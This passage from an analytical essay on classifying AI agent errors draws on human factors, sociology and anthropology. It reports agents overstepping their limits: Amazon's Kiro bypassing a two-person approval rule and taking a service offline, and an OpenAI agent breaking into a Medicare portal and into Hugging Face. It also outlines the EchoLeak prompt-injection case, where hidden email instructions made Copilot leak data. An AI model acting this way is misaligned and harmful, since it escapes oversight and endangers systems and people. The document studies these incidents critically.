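*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which adapts this approach to AI, lists the four levels of HFACS: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Someone investigating the invented clinic's wrong bookings could record the agent's slips as unsafe acts and the interruptions before them as a precondition. The unstaffed checking desk would be unsafe supervision, and any cut to the clinic's budget for checking staff would be an organisational influence.

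### What an error looks like and what caused it

Erik Hollnagel, another human factors researcher, separated the observable form of an error, its phenotype, from its cause, its genotype. Bolton lists the nine simplest phenotypes. A person can start or finish an action too early or too late, omit it, jump ahead to a later one, go back to an earlier one, repeat the last one, or insert an unplanned one. These combine into larger patterns. For example, swapping two neighbouring steps is a skip followed by a jump back.

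Anyone with the plan and a log of the actions can identify a phenotype, and so can a program. To find the genotype, an investigator has to explain the behaviour. A person may omit a step because they were interrupted, or because they checked their progress at the wrong moment and believed they had already done the step. Bolton notes that engineers mostly use Hollnagel's phenotypes to detect errors automatically or simulate them, while designers use Reason's categories to find and remove the causes.

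### Error as a cause or as a symptom

Even a correct label may explain very little. In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, Sidney Dekker contrasts two views of human error. On the old view, error causes accidents, and an investigation can end once it has found who went wrong. On the new view, error is a symptom of deeper trouble, so the investigation starts when an error is found. The investigator then has to work out why the person's actions made sense at the time.

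Dekker describes a private jet that pitched violently during its descent, killing seven passengers who were not wearing seatbelts. Prosecutors charged the pilots, who had ignored a warning light and had not switched on the seatbelt sign. But the aircraft had been flying with the fault for a long time, the light had become meaningless, and no manual or checklist covered how to respond to it. Other pilots would have faced the same fault and lack of guidance.

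Dekker's criticism applies to labels for managers, such as "managerial deficiencies", as well as labels for pilots. An investigator who fills in all four levels of HFACS and then stops has moved the blame upwards without explaining why the managers' decisions seemed reasonable to them. This is a fair criticism of how people use HFACS, but it leaves a practical problem, because managers also work under pressure from others and an investigation has to end somewhere.

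Blaming a model is more useful than blaming a pilot when the problem is in training, because developers who retrain a model can replace every copy of it, whereas dismissing a pilot does nothing about the next one. But if the problem is a broken tool or an ambiguous instruction, the new model will face the same conditions as the old one.

### Sorting the causes of an agent's error

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three groups. System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, human feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the software that connects the model to its user and tools. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as a vague request, an unavailable tool or a web page with malicious text. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent does under these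 conditions, and they are the causes closest to the harm.

The framework divides cognitive errors into four stages. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding assistant that has to add Stripe payments to a web application.

| Stage | What the agent fails to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Notice an input or give it enough attention | Overlooks existing code and plans a duplicate |
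| Understanding | Work out what the input means for the task | Doesn't realise that subscriptions need code for repeat billing |
| Decision-making | Weigh up and choose a course of action | Builds its own card form although Stripe's is more secure |
| Action execution | Carry out the actions properly | Leaves out the code that handles errors |

These stages don't match Reason's kinds exactly. Forgetting a goal would be a lapse for Reason, but the framework lists it under decision-making. The stages do, however, separate events that a typology of harms would combine. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database could record both as collisions with similar injuries, although the first suggests that the vehicle failed to detect something and the second that it failed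 to understand what it detected.

The case study is EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. (If nobody exploited the weakness before Microsoft fixed it, EchoLeak was a hazard, not an incident, in the OECD's terms.) The system factor was scaffolding that did not filter out the instructions or block the reply. The contextual factor was an inbox that strangers could email. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

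To settle such questions, investigators need three sets of records. Activity logs should cover each component and include the prompts, the outside information the agent received, its written reasoning and its actions. System documentation should identify the exact version and settings and list recent changes. In serious cases, investigators should also have enough access to rerun the event. Tool records should show what the agent could do with each tool, what errors occurred and the tool's state before and after. Public incident databases contain almost none of this information because they rely mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions.

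Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports should include redacted logs and that developers should keep the full logs for investigators. But much of the evidence may be gone before investigators can see it. When they wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing.

The framework is still a proposal. Its makers applied it to one case using public information and did not test whether two investigators would classify the same incident the same way. The framework borrows from HFACS, which has levels for supervision and organisational influences, but its list of factors does not cover staffing or management at the organisation that uses the agent. An investigator who followed the list closely could explain the clinic agent's slips without asking about the checking desk.

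### Sorting the errors of people who use agents

Human factors researchers also classify what goes wrong for the person using a system. Mode errors can occur with any device that has several states. An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its user did not expect. A person over-relies on a system by accepting its output or leaving it unsupervised when they should not, and under-relies on it by rejecting or ignoring sound help.

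Researchers developed many of these ideas by studying trained operators of machines with fixed functions. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) mentioned these ideas as background but built a new typology from incidents involving ordinary users. They searched 3,754 records in two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, for agent products, an "agentic" tag and words in titles. After removing duplicates and screening 950 candidates against the source reports, they kept 695 incidents in which a deployed agent's interaction with people caused a failure or harm.

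Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of these incidents, grouped the descriptions and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They then labelled 139 incidents independently, and their agreement on the failure modes (kappa) ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. They also recorded the agent's autonomy as low if a person took part in each of its contributions, and high if the person only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results.

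The typology has 12 failure modes, and one incident can involve several.

| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance of information | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | 261 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
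| | No timely intervention | 60 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 54 | 5 |

The older categories reappear here under other names. Some users of Meta's AI app did not fully realise that it was publishing their personal conversations in a public feed. This resembles a mode error, but Wang and colleagues class it as limited visibility. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. This was an automation surprise, which Wang and colleagues class as a boundary violation.

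Over-reliance falls under more than one mode. A Tesla driver died after using Autopilot for 37 of the last 41 minutes of his journey, with his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time despite 13 warnings. Wang and colleagues treat this as dependency built up over months of uneventful use. They classify a report with invented references, which the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government, as an undetected failure because nothing about the references looked wrong until an academic checked them.

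No failure mode covers under-reliance, probably because of the source material. If a doctor ignores a correct warning from an AI system and the patient suffers, a journalist is unlikely to report the case as an AI incident. Researchers can find under-reliance by comparing people's decisions with the advice they received. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, accurate models did not help their users, but that overall result doesn't show whether people rejected good answers or never obtained them.

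Wang and colleagues conclude that people's ability to see, stop and undo an agent's actions depends on how an organisation deploys the agent as well as on the model. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. James Reason would call the inherited access a latent condition. A more capable model might have avoided the outage, but the approval rule would still have been easy to bypass.

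The incidents support this conclusion but do not test it, because the researchers did not compare the same model on the same task under different arrangements. The high-autonomy cases come mostly from later years, so some differences between the two columns may reflect newer products. The counts also do not show how common each failure is, because they depend on what people reported. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed around 230 incidents, about a quarter of those that qualified. All 23 fitted the existing modes, which suggests the list is fairly complete for publicly reported failures.

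### Do the categories assume a human mind?

Terms such as "slip" and "lapse" suggest both a cause, limited attention or memory, and remedies that work on people. An agent may produce the same behaviour in a different way, and the label could then lead an investigator to look for the wrong cause.

In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) develops this objection for computer code. Human programmers write insecure code because they don't know about a threat, underestimate it, overlook something or face a deadline, whereas language models write it because their training data contained insecure code. In one of the paper's examples, someone preparing training data accidentally replaces a C++ output command with Python's "print", and the model then writes faulty C++ every time. An investigator could reasonably call this a rule-based mistake, but a clearer procedure would not fix it while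 the bad data remained.

The paper's claim that models cannot recognise their own failures without humans defining them is too strong. Bi and colleagues found that capable agents often notice and repair early mistakes. But the paper's argument about causes doesn't depend on that claim, because two systems that both correct themselves can still go wrong for different reasons.

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) focuses more on how errors are distributed. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, in clusters, and more often when tired, and they often admit that they don't know. According to the essay, language models make mistakes at seemingly random points and sound just as confident when they are wrong. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get worse at repetitive work, but rotation would not help a model. Asking a model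 the same question many times in different words can help, whereas a person would soon refuse to answer.

Schneier and Sanders offer no measurements. They also describe similarities between human and AI errors. Small changes in wording affect both models' answers and people's replies to opinion polls, and some tricks that manipulate people also work on models. Their point about confidence matters most for over-reliance. Someone checking a colleague's report can look harder at the parts where the colleague seemed unsure. A reader of the Deloitte report had no such clue, so a checking procedure that works for human authors may fail for AI even if the errors belong to the same categories.

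The usual reply is that the categories need only describe behaviour. Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or actions, and say that the term implies no human-like mental state. Wang and colleagues likewise based each failure mode on evidence in the source reports rather than on inferred intentions. The reply works best for Hollnagel's phenotypes. If a log records only four steps of a five-step procedure, the omission is the same whether a nurse or an agent made it.

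Classifying errors by phenotype works less well for open-ended tasks, because a phenotype is a departure from a plan. An agent that repairs a program may take dozens of steps that nobody specified, most of them harmless. Counting every unplanned step as an error would produce a long list with little bearing on safety.

Long before language models existed, Norman objected that sorting errors into omissions, substitutions and the like does not help anyone understand the mechanisms behind them. The action alone doesn't show whether an error was a slip or a mistake, because that depends on what the person was trying to do. Norman mostly analysed slips that someone had written down immediately, with a note of what the person had been thinking where possible. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to that note is its written reasoning, which Ezell and colleagues acknowledge does not always reflect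 how the model reached its answer. In the EchoLeak case, the leaked data would fit either a failure of understanding or a failure of decision-making.

Investigators can rerun an agent from the same starting point with one thing changed, which they can't do with a person. If the coding assistant stops duplicating code once the existing code appears at the top of its instructions, it had probably overlooked that code before. "Failed to notice" then describes a pattern of behaviour across many runs, without assuming anything about a mind. These reruns require the exact model version and complete logs, and they can be expensive when failures are rare. An agent that fails once in 30 attempts may need hundreds of runs under each condition before a difference is clear.

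Even this test may not show whether the clinic agent's three skipped confirmations were lapses or violations. An investigator could repeat those bookings with a reminder just before each confirmation was due. If the agent skipped the step again, it probably had not forgotten. If it confirmed every booking, the reminder would be a useful remedy, but the cause would still be unclear, because a reminder can help an agent that forgot and can also deter one that was ignoring the rule.

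## The sociological view: failure as a product of organisations and systems

To find out why the clinic's checking desk was unstaffed, an investigator has to look beyond the agent's log to the clinic's budget, its rota and the people who approved them. Sociologists of organisations start with these and explain an accident by the arrangements that made it possible.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

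"Mistakes at Work" (1951), an essay by the University of Chicago sociologist Everett Hughes, compares how occupations deal with error. A burst pipe is an emergency for the householder but routine for the plumber. People who do the same risky task every day will probably get it badly wrong at some point, so members of an occupation develop shared explanations that spread the blame. They also tend to claim that only colleagues know enough to say whether a bad result was a mistake. Hughes thought clients hire experts partly to avoid the guilt of making the error themselves, and that this makes them quicker to accuse the expert when something goes wrong.

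The group that sets the standard of correctness therefore often has an interest in the verdict. When the goals of the work are vague, people can defend themselves by saying they followed the accepted procedure. A teacher who followed the approved methods can blame a pupil's failure on the pupil. The goals of AI safety are vague too, and a company that has run all the usual benchmarks can defend itself in a similar way if its product causes harm.

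Charles Bosk, another sociologist, spent 18 months in the 1970s among trainee surgeons at an American teaching hospital. As Bosk describes in *Forgive and Remember*, a patient's death didn't settle whether anyone had made an error, because surgeons can do everything right and still lose a patient. Senior surgeons distinguished four kinds of error:

- A technical error is a failure of skill, such as a badly tied stitch.
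- A judgmental error is a poor decision about treatment, such as operating too late.
- A normative error is a breach of a trainee's duties, such as hiding a complication from the senior surgeon.
- A quasi-normative error breaks a rule that only one senior surgeon insists on, such as closing the skin with staples instead of stitches.

The seniors expected trainees to make technical and judgmental errors, and usually forgave them if the trainee reported them promptly and learned from them. They were much harsher about normative errors, because they could not trust someone who concealed problems. Two trainees could injure patients in the same way and be judged differently, depending on whom they told and when. James Reason's category of violations also covers conduct, but Bosk's typology gives far more weight to what people do after something goes wrong.

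### Accidents that no single part explains

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow classified whole systems by two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. It has tight coupling if one step quickly leads to the next, in a fixed order and with little slack for anyone to intervene.

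A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, since a breach floods the valley quickly but predictably. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since its departments affect each other in unexpected ways but most of the resulting problems can wait. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning that they follow from the system's structure, though they may be rare.

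Complexity matters because nobody can test every combination of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and testing each part alone covers none of them. Coupling determines whether people can notice an unexpected interaction and stop it before it spreads. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies this research to AI, mentions a badly formatted update to a popular security program that crashed computers around the world in 2024 and disrupted transport and financial markets.

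Most of the accidents Perrow describes involved several small failures that would have been harmless on their own. Kroll and colleagues cite the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as one in which every part worked as designed. The operators told investigators that they had followed procedure, and the investigation did not trace the explosion to a broken component. Engineers had made apparently minor changes to the control rods and kept poor records of them. Whether anything failed at Chernobyl depends on the standard of correctness. The rods matched their design, but the design was dangerous in the state the reactor had reached. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a failure of the specification.

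### How warning signs become normal

While Perrow's theory concerns the structure of a system, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how the people running one can gradually lose sight of a danger they have already noticed. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the loss of the American space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape.

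Engineers had known for years that the rings were sometimes damaged in flight, although the design allowed for none. After each such flight, they analysed the damage, found reasons to consider it acceptable, and approved the next launch. Damage they had once treated as a warning came to seem normal, and slightly worse damage then looked like a small step. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

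On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The engineers could object but had no power to stop the launch.

Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules. Normalised deviance differs from a violation because the standard itself moves. An inspector who compared each decision with the rules in force would have found little wrong. Some writers on health care use Vaughan's phrase for staff who routinely break rules, which is a different problem and easier to detect. An AI company could drift in Vaughan's sense if a model slightly exceeded a safety limit without causing visible harm, and the company raised the limit for that reason. Each change might be carefully justified, so an evaluator would need to compare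 the limits over several releases.

### Safety as a problem of control

The engineer Nancy Leveson based a method of analysis on the idea that safety is a property of the whole system. Her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent and identify the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, from regulators and managers down to machines. Commands, called control actions, go down the diagram and feedback goes up.

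The analysts consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. In the invented clinic, suppose the loss is a patient going without necessary care, and the control action is the manager's decision to suspend the booking agent.

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action when safety requires it | The manager leaves the agent running with a wrong rule about opening hours |
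| Someone takes the action when it creates a hazard | The manager suspends the agent on a morning when nobody is free to answer the phone |
| Someone takes the action too early, too late or in the wrong order | The manager suspends the agent after the wrong confirmations have gone out |
| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | The manager restarts the agent before anyone has corrected the rule |

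The analysts then look for the conditions that could produce each unsafe action. For example, patients might complain to the receptionist, who has no reason to tell the manager, so the manager believes the agent is working well. The problem is the missing feedback, since nobody has been careless and no part is broken. The clinic could also send complaints to the manager, but Leveson would prefer a redesign that removes the hazard, such as a calendar that rejects appointments outside opening hours.

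STAMP does not estimate the probability of an accident, because Leveson considers such probabilities unknowable. Traditional risk assessments often multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards. If three safeguards each fail independently once in 100 occasions, all three will fail together once in a million. But if a single staff shortage can disable all three, the true figure could be close to one in 100. Assessors will miss this unless they have already thought of the shortage.

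The quality of the diagram limits the quality of the analysis. Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP but warn that the more detailed a diagram is, the more easily people will mistake a passed analysis for proof that the system is safe. They also leave open whether the method suits AI models, which learn much of their behaviour from examples instead of following a written procedure.

### *Unsafe at any AUC*

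The title of *Unsafe at any AUC* refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about the American car industry. Manufacturers had blamed crashes on drivers and roads, and Nader drew attention to the cars' design. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for classifiers. For a filter that screens requests to a chatbot, it is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous request gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC summarises the filter's performance over all thresholds, but it does not measure what happens to the requests afterwards.

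From the literature on past disasters, Kroll and colleagues derive six kinds of organisational failure and find a counterpart for each in AI.

| Organisational failure | Cases | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Treating benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Bad incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers who cannot veto a release |
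| Permanent rush | Chernobyl, the submarine USS Scorpion | Test versions that others already depend on |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Sidelining research on harms |
| Taking safe components for a safe system | Chernobyl | Relying on filters and guard models |
| Passing on responsibility | Uber's self-driving car, Air France flight 447 | Blaming the human "in the loop" |

Silicon Valley Bank is the most instructive case for evaluators because its test worked. The bank's risk staff found that rising interest rates would endanger its bond portfolio, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and it collapsed.

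Boeing argued to regulators that the 737 MAX's new flight-control subsystem was safe because it had performed well on a military tanker. This evidence came from the wrong setting, because the subsystem on the 737 MAX differed in important ways. Boeing did not explain these differences to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. In 2018, an automated Uber car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although people who only monitor automation tend to lose concentration. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system.

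The Scorpion is one of the weaker cases, because the US Navy never established why the submarine sank, and its shortened overhaul may have had nothing to do with it. The six categories also overlap. Chernobyl appears under several of them, so they are more useful as a list of things to investigate than as a way to count accidents.

Kroll and colleagues conclude that good benchmark scores are necessary for responsible design but can't establish safety. Scores for bias, robustness or alignment describe the model, which is only one component, while safety is a property of the whole system in use and depends on how the model interacts with other components, users and rules. A test also protects nobody if managers release the product whatever the result. Better performance can even increase harm, as when more accurate face recognition makes surveillance more effective.

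This argument is right that passing a component test can't justify releasing a model, but failing one can justify stopping a release. If a model gives workable instructions for a nerve agent, evaluators don't need to study the company's management to know that releasing it without safeguards would be dangerous.

The paper is less convincing when it dismisses risk "from AI" as a distraction from risks that arise in particular systems. An agent that works for hours without supervision makes many decisions that people used to make. Its behaviour when it meets an obstacle is a property of the model and can matter as much as anything the organisation does.

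### The Medicare portal breach

An event in 2026 involved both kinds of failure. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent tasked with researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models.

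The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another government body. It then found that it could run commands on the Medicare portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

The documents also show how long the news took to travel.

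| Date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems | 83 |
| 11 September | Government security staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

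A test of the model could have detected the agent's willingness to get around access controls, but it could not have detected anything in the table. The AI Incident Database also focuses on the agent. Its summary describes the break-in and mentions that OpenAI notified the government, but leaves out the wait.

In Bosk's terms, the delay resembles a normative error, and it angered the Australian government at least as much as the break-in did. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and accepted that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry his company would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic competes with OpenAI, however, and said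 it had not faced such a situation itself.

How people classified the event may have slowed the response. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tip-offs, where staff handled it like any other report of a software flaw. A later review by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, concluded that official procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed for a novel event of this kind. Uncertainty about how new the event was kept officials from considering its wider implications early. OpenAI also has separate routes for different kinds of incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company treated thousands of unexpected posts by its agents on a German-language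 wiki as misalignment, but handled its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a security incident. An organisation's error typology can therefore determine who hears about a failure, as well as how evaluators count it.

The choice of unit also affects the remedy. If the failure is only the break-in, OpenAI should retrain the model or restrict its internet access. If the failure includes the delay in reporting, OpenAI also needs a reporting rule, because a better-behaved model would not have improved its reporting. Kwon promised immediate notification, extra monitoring during training, and a review of agents' tests back to November 2025. PM&C recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, though faster reporting would not have prevented this break-in.

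In this case, testing the model is hard to separate from studying the organisation. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the agents gained access during "internal training and evaluation", so the evaluation was itself part of the hazardous system. Auditors of the company would have to ask why an agent with weaker safeguards could reach a government website at all.

The timeline does not show why OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the breach. Staff may have been reluctant to pass on bad news, or the people who knew may not have been the people who dealt with governments. The security team was also searching through billions of runs, so it may have had too much to do. Each explanation matches or comes close to one of the organisational failures in *Unsafe at any AUC*.

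### Can organisations run dangerous systems safely?

Perrow doubted that good management could prevent accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow central orders immediately, and he thought no organisation could do both. Adding safeguards might not help either, since each safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest.

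From the 1980s, other researchers answered by studying organisations that seemed to manage it, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They called these high-reliability organisations. On an American aircraft carrier, officers normally give the orders, but even a junior sailor on the flight deck who notices a danger can halt operations. Authority moves to whoever has the relevant information, then moves back.

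Such organisations treat small irregularities and near misses as information about the whole system. They value maintenance, give several people overlapping duties so they can check each other's work, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to find someone to punish. *Unsafe at any AUC* also describes two exercises that suit software companies. In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and lists reasons why it might have, which lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. In chaos engineering, staff deliberately cause faults in a working system to practise recovering from them.

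Copying a practice doesn't guarantee its benefits. Experiments on team decisions have found that appointing a devil's advocate has limited effect when others know the person is only playing a role. In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) observes that "safety culture" has become a common explanation for accidents and a common recipe for improvement, and criticises engineers who treat culture like an operating system they can install.

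Software companies have a practice that gives warnings real force. Engineers responsible for keeping a service running agree on an error budget with managers in advance. If the service has to be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the company postpones new features. Managers can usually override the rule, but they have to justify doing so afterwards. Thiokol's engineers had no such agreement. An AI company could make a similar one about safety tests, although downtime is much easier to measure than potential harm, and customers complain about an outage immediately.

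Research on high-reliability organisations shows that some hazardous operations have had excellent records for long periods, but it is weaker evidence about why. Researchers chose these organisations for their success, and less successful ones may have used many of the same practices. A clean record can also be luck. An operation with a true accident rate of 3 in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of running 1,000 times without an accident.

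Leveson takes a position between the two sides on added safeguards. A new control can reduce risk if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking that model against the real system, but a control added without this work may increase risk. Removing a hazard by redesign avoids the dispute, since it can make a system both safer and simpler.

### Explaining accidents after the fact

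Critics object that sociologists can always find an organisational cause once they know a disaster has happened. Deadlines, disagreements and ignored emails look like warnings in hindsight, but almost every large organisation has them, including those where nothing goes wrong.

A study of accidents alone has the same weakness as a typology built only from agents' failed runs. Suppose that 150 of a country's 200 chemical plants work under constant time pressure, and that three of these plants and one of the others have a serious accident. The accident rate is 2% in both groups (3 of 150 and 1 of 50), so these figures give no reason to think that pressure made any difference. But an investigator who studies only the accidents will find time pressure in three out of four and may conclude that it is a major cause.

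Apart from their examples of good practice, Kroll and colleagues rely mainly on cases that ended badly, so the objection applies to their list. They also acknowledge that although an accident proves a system unsafe, the absence of accidents doesn't prove it safe. The objection applies less to Vaughan's study, which avoids judging NASA's engineers by the outcome by reconstructing what they knew at each launch and why their decisions seemed reasonable then. But the study covers only one organisation and can't show how often similar drift ends harmlessly.

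It is harder to predict accidents with Perrow's theory, which implies that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually have serious accidents, but not when, or which system will be next. A decade without an accident therefore doesn't count against the theory. Complexity and coupling also have no agreed scale. An AI agent with access to email, payments and a company's files seems both complex and tightly coupled, because its tools can affect each other in unplanned ways and it acts within seconds. Two analysts could still disagree about whether it is more dangerous than a version that must ask permission before each payment. A regulator who wants to compare two AI companies can get a number, even if a poor one, from a benchmark but not from Perrow's theory.

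STAMP is less open to the charge of hindsight because analysts can apply it before anything happens. They can list the unsafe control actions they expect, seal the list, and compare it with the following year's incidents. If most incidents were missing from the list, the analysis would clearly have failed. Investigators can also rerun AI agents to compare how often the same models fail under different rules and divisions of labour.

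## The anthropological view: error as a judgement people make in a setting

The invented clinic's patients would count 80 bookings as wrong, while staff who compare bookings with the record would count 30. Anthropologists of AI study why people disagree about what is wrong and whose verdict people act on. Their central claim is that an event becomes an error when someone with standing calls it one. A person has standing if others act on their verdict, as they usually do on a manager's or a regulator's. A patient who can't keep an appointment may be certain the booking is wrong, but the form won't change until somebody who controls it agrees.

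Many researchers who take this view work in communication studies or in science and technology studies, which examines how people make and use technical knowledge. They rely mostly on fieldwork, documents and their own involvement in cases.

### Where people locate an error

In *Oops?*, Ananny and Hudson (2025) describe errors as relations between people and machines, and ask who has the power to diagnose a failure, repair it and assign responsibility. *Oops?* introduces a collection of essays, so it offers a way of looking at errors rather than a field study. One example is a series of false fire evacuation alerts sent to phones in Los Angeles in January 2025. An engineer could log each alert as a false positive. Officials also worried that residents would ignore later, accurate alerts, and that this damage would appear only at the next fire.

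*Troublesome Encounters with Algorithms that go Beyond Computational Processes*, by Meunier, Gray and Ricci, describes a smaller case in which a home security camera kept mistaking patterns in the snow for human faces. Its owner had to walk round the garden stamping out the patterns, which is work that a count of false positives would leave out.

The most detailed case is in *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error*, where Ananny (2022) describes serving on a task force at the University of Southern California after teaching moved online in 2020. The university used software that watched students through their cameras during exams and flagged behaviour that might indicate cheating. The task force confirmed that the software's face detector had a higher error rate for students with dark skin. The vendor promised an update but would not let the university have the improvement independently verified.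 It also suggested that students of colour light their faces from the front and keep their heads still.

Members of the task force could see the error in several places, and each implied a different remedy.

| Where the error could lie | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The face detector | An update from the vendor |
| An unreliable program | Stop using that program |
| Mass surveillance of students | End all online proctoring and plagiarism detection |
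| Classes too large for other kinds of assessment | Smaller classes |
| The idea of supervised exams | An honour code |

The university stopped using the program and kept its plagiarism software and large classes. Ananny argues that the choice of remedy shows which parts of the problem an institution considers important and within its control. The task force found no evidence that the program had harmed anyone, so under the OECD's definitions the case was at most a hazard. Ananny gives no error rates, and one committee's experience can't show how often institutions prefer a narrow remedy. But the account shows people choosing a unit of analysis, a choice that most evaluation reports omit.

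Ananny also argues that an algorithmic mistake becomes a public problem, rather than a fault for a company to fix privately in its own time, when people see it as impossible to opt out of, requiring collective action and having shared consequences. The exam software fits because students usually could not refuse it and still take the test. The same face detector might fail just as often on dark skin in an optional photo app, but users could delete the app.

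### Who sets the standard

Machine learning researchers count errors against a target, and fieldworkers have watched people make these targets. For *How to Make a Forest*, Lin (2020) sat with Munir, a technician in Bandung, Indonesia, who outlined buildings on satellite images for the national mapping agency. *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* points out that people also make the decisions behind any algorithmic decision, including what error threshold is acceptable.

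In *From Bias to Repair*, Lin and Jackson (2023) studied these negotiations ethnographically, by spending time with people at work in a government institution and a non-profit organisation. They found that data scientists did more with errors than try to eliminate them. An error could reveal how much a project depended on labellers and subject experts whose work people had overlooked while the system ran smoothly. It could also bring new people into the project or change whose expertise counted. For example, if a crop map keeps confusing two plants, the team may have to consult a farmer, who then has a say in what the labels mean.

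People sometimes agree on the facts but disagree about what counts as an error. In *Edges, Seams, and Ecotones* (2025), Lin and Jackson describe fieldwork on Indonesian peatlands, which store large amounts of carbon and burn easily once plantations have drained them. Indonesian regulations protect peat that is at least 3 metres deep. A government scientist told the researchers in 2019 that 1 metre was enough, because all peat is susceptible to fire. Scientists in the field jump on the ground to feel whether it is springy, and sweep away debris to check for smoke from fires below.

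Suppose a mapping program marks a site with 2 metres of peat as unprotected. The label is correct under the regulation but wrong under the scientist's 1-metre rule. More accurate depth measurements would not settle the disagreement, because nobody disputes the depth. The scientist wants a map that helps prevent fires, while the regulation sets a legal boundary that officials drew up when Indonesia had no earlier peat map. Lin and Jackson quote only one scientist on the 1-metre rule, so the case doesn't show how widely others use it.

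### Hallucination and flawed knowledge

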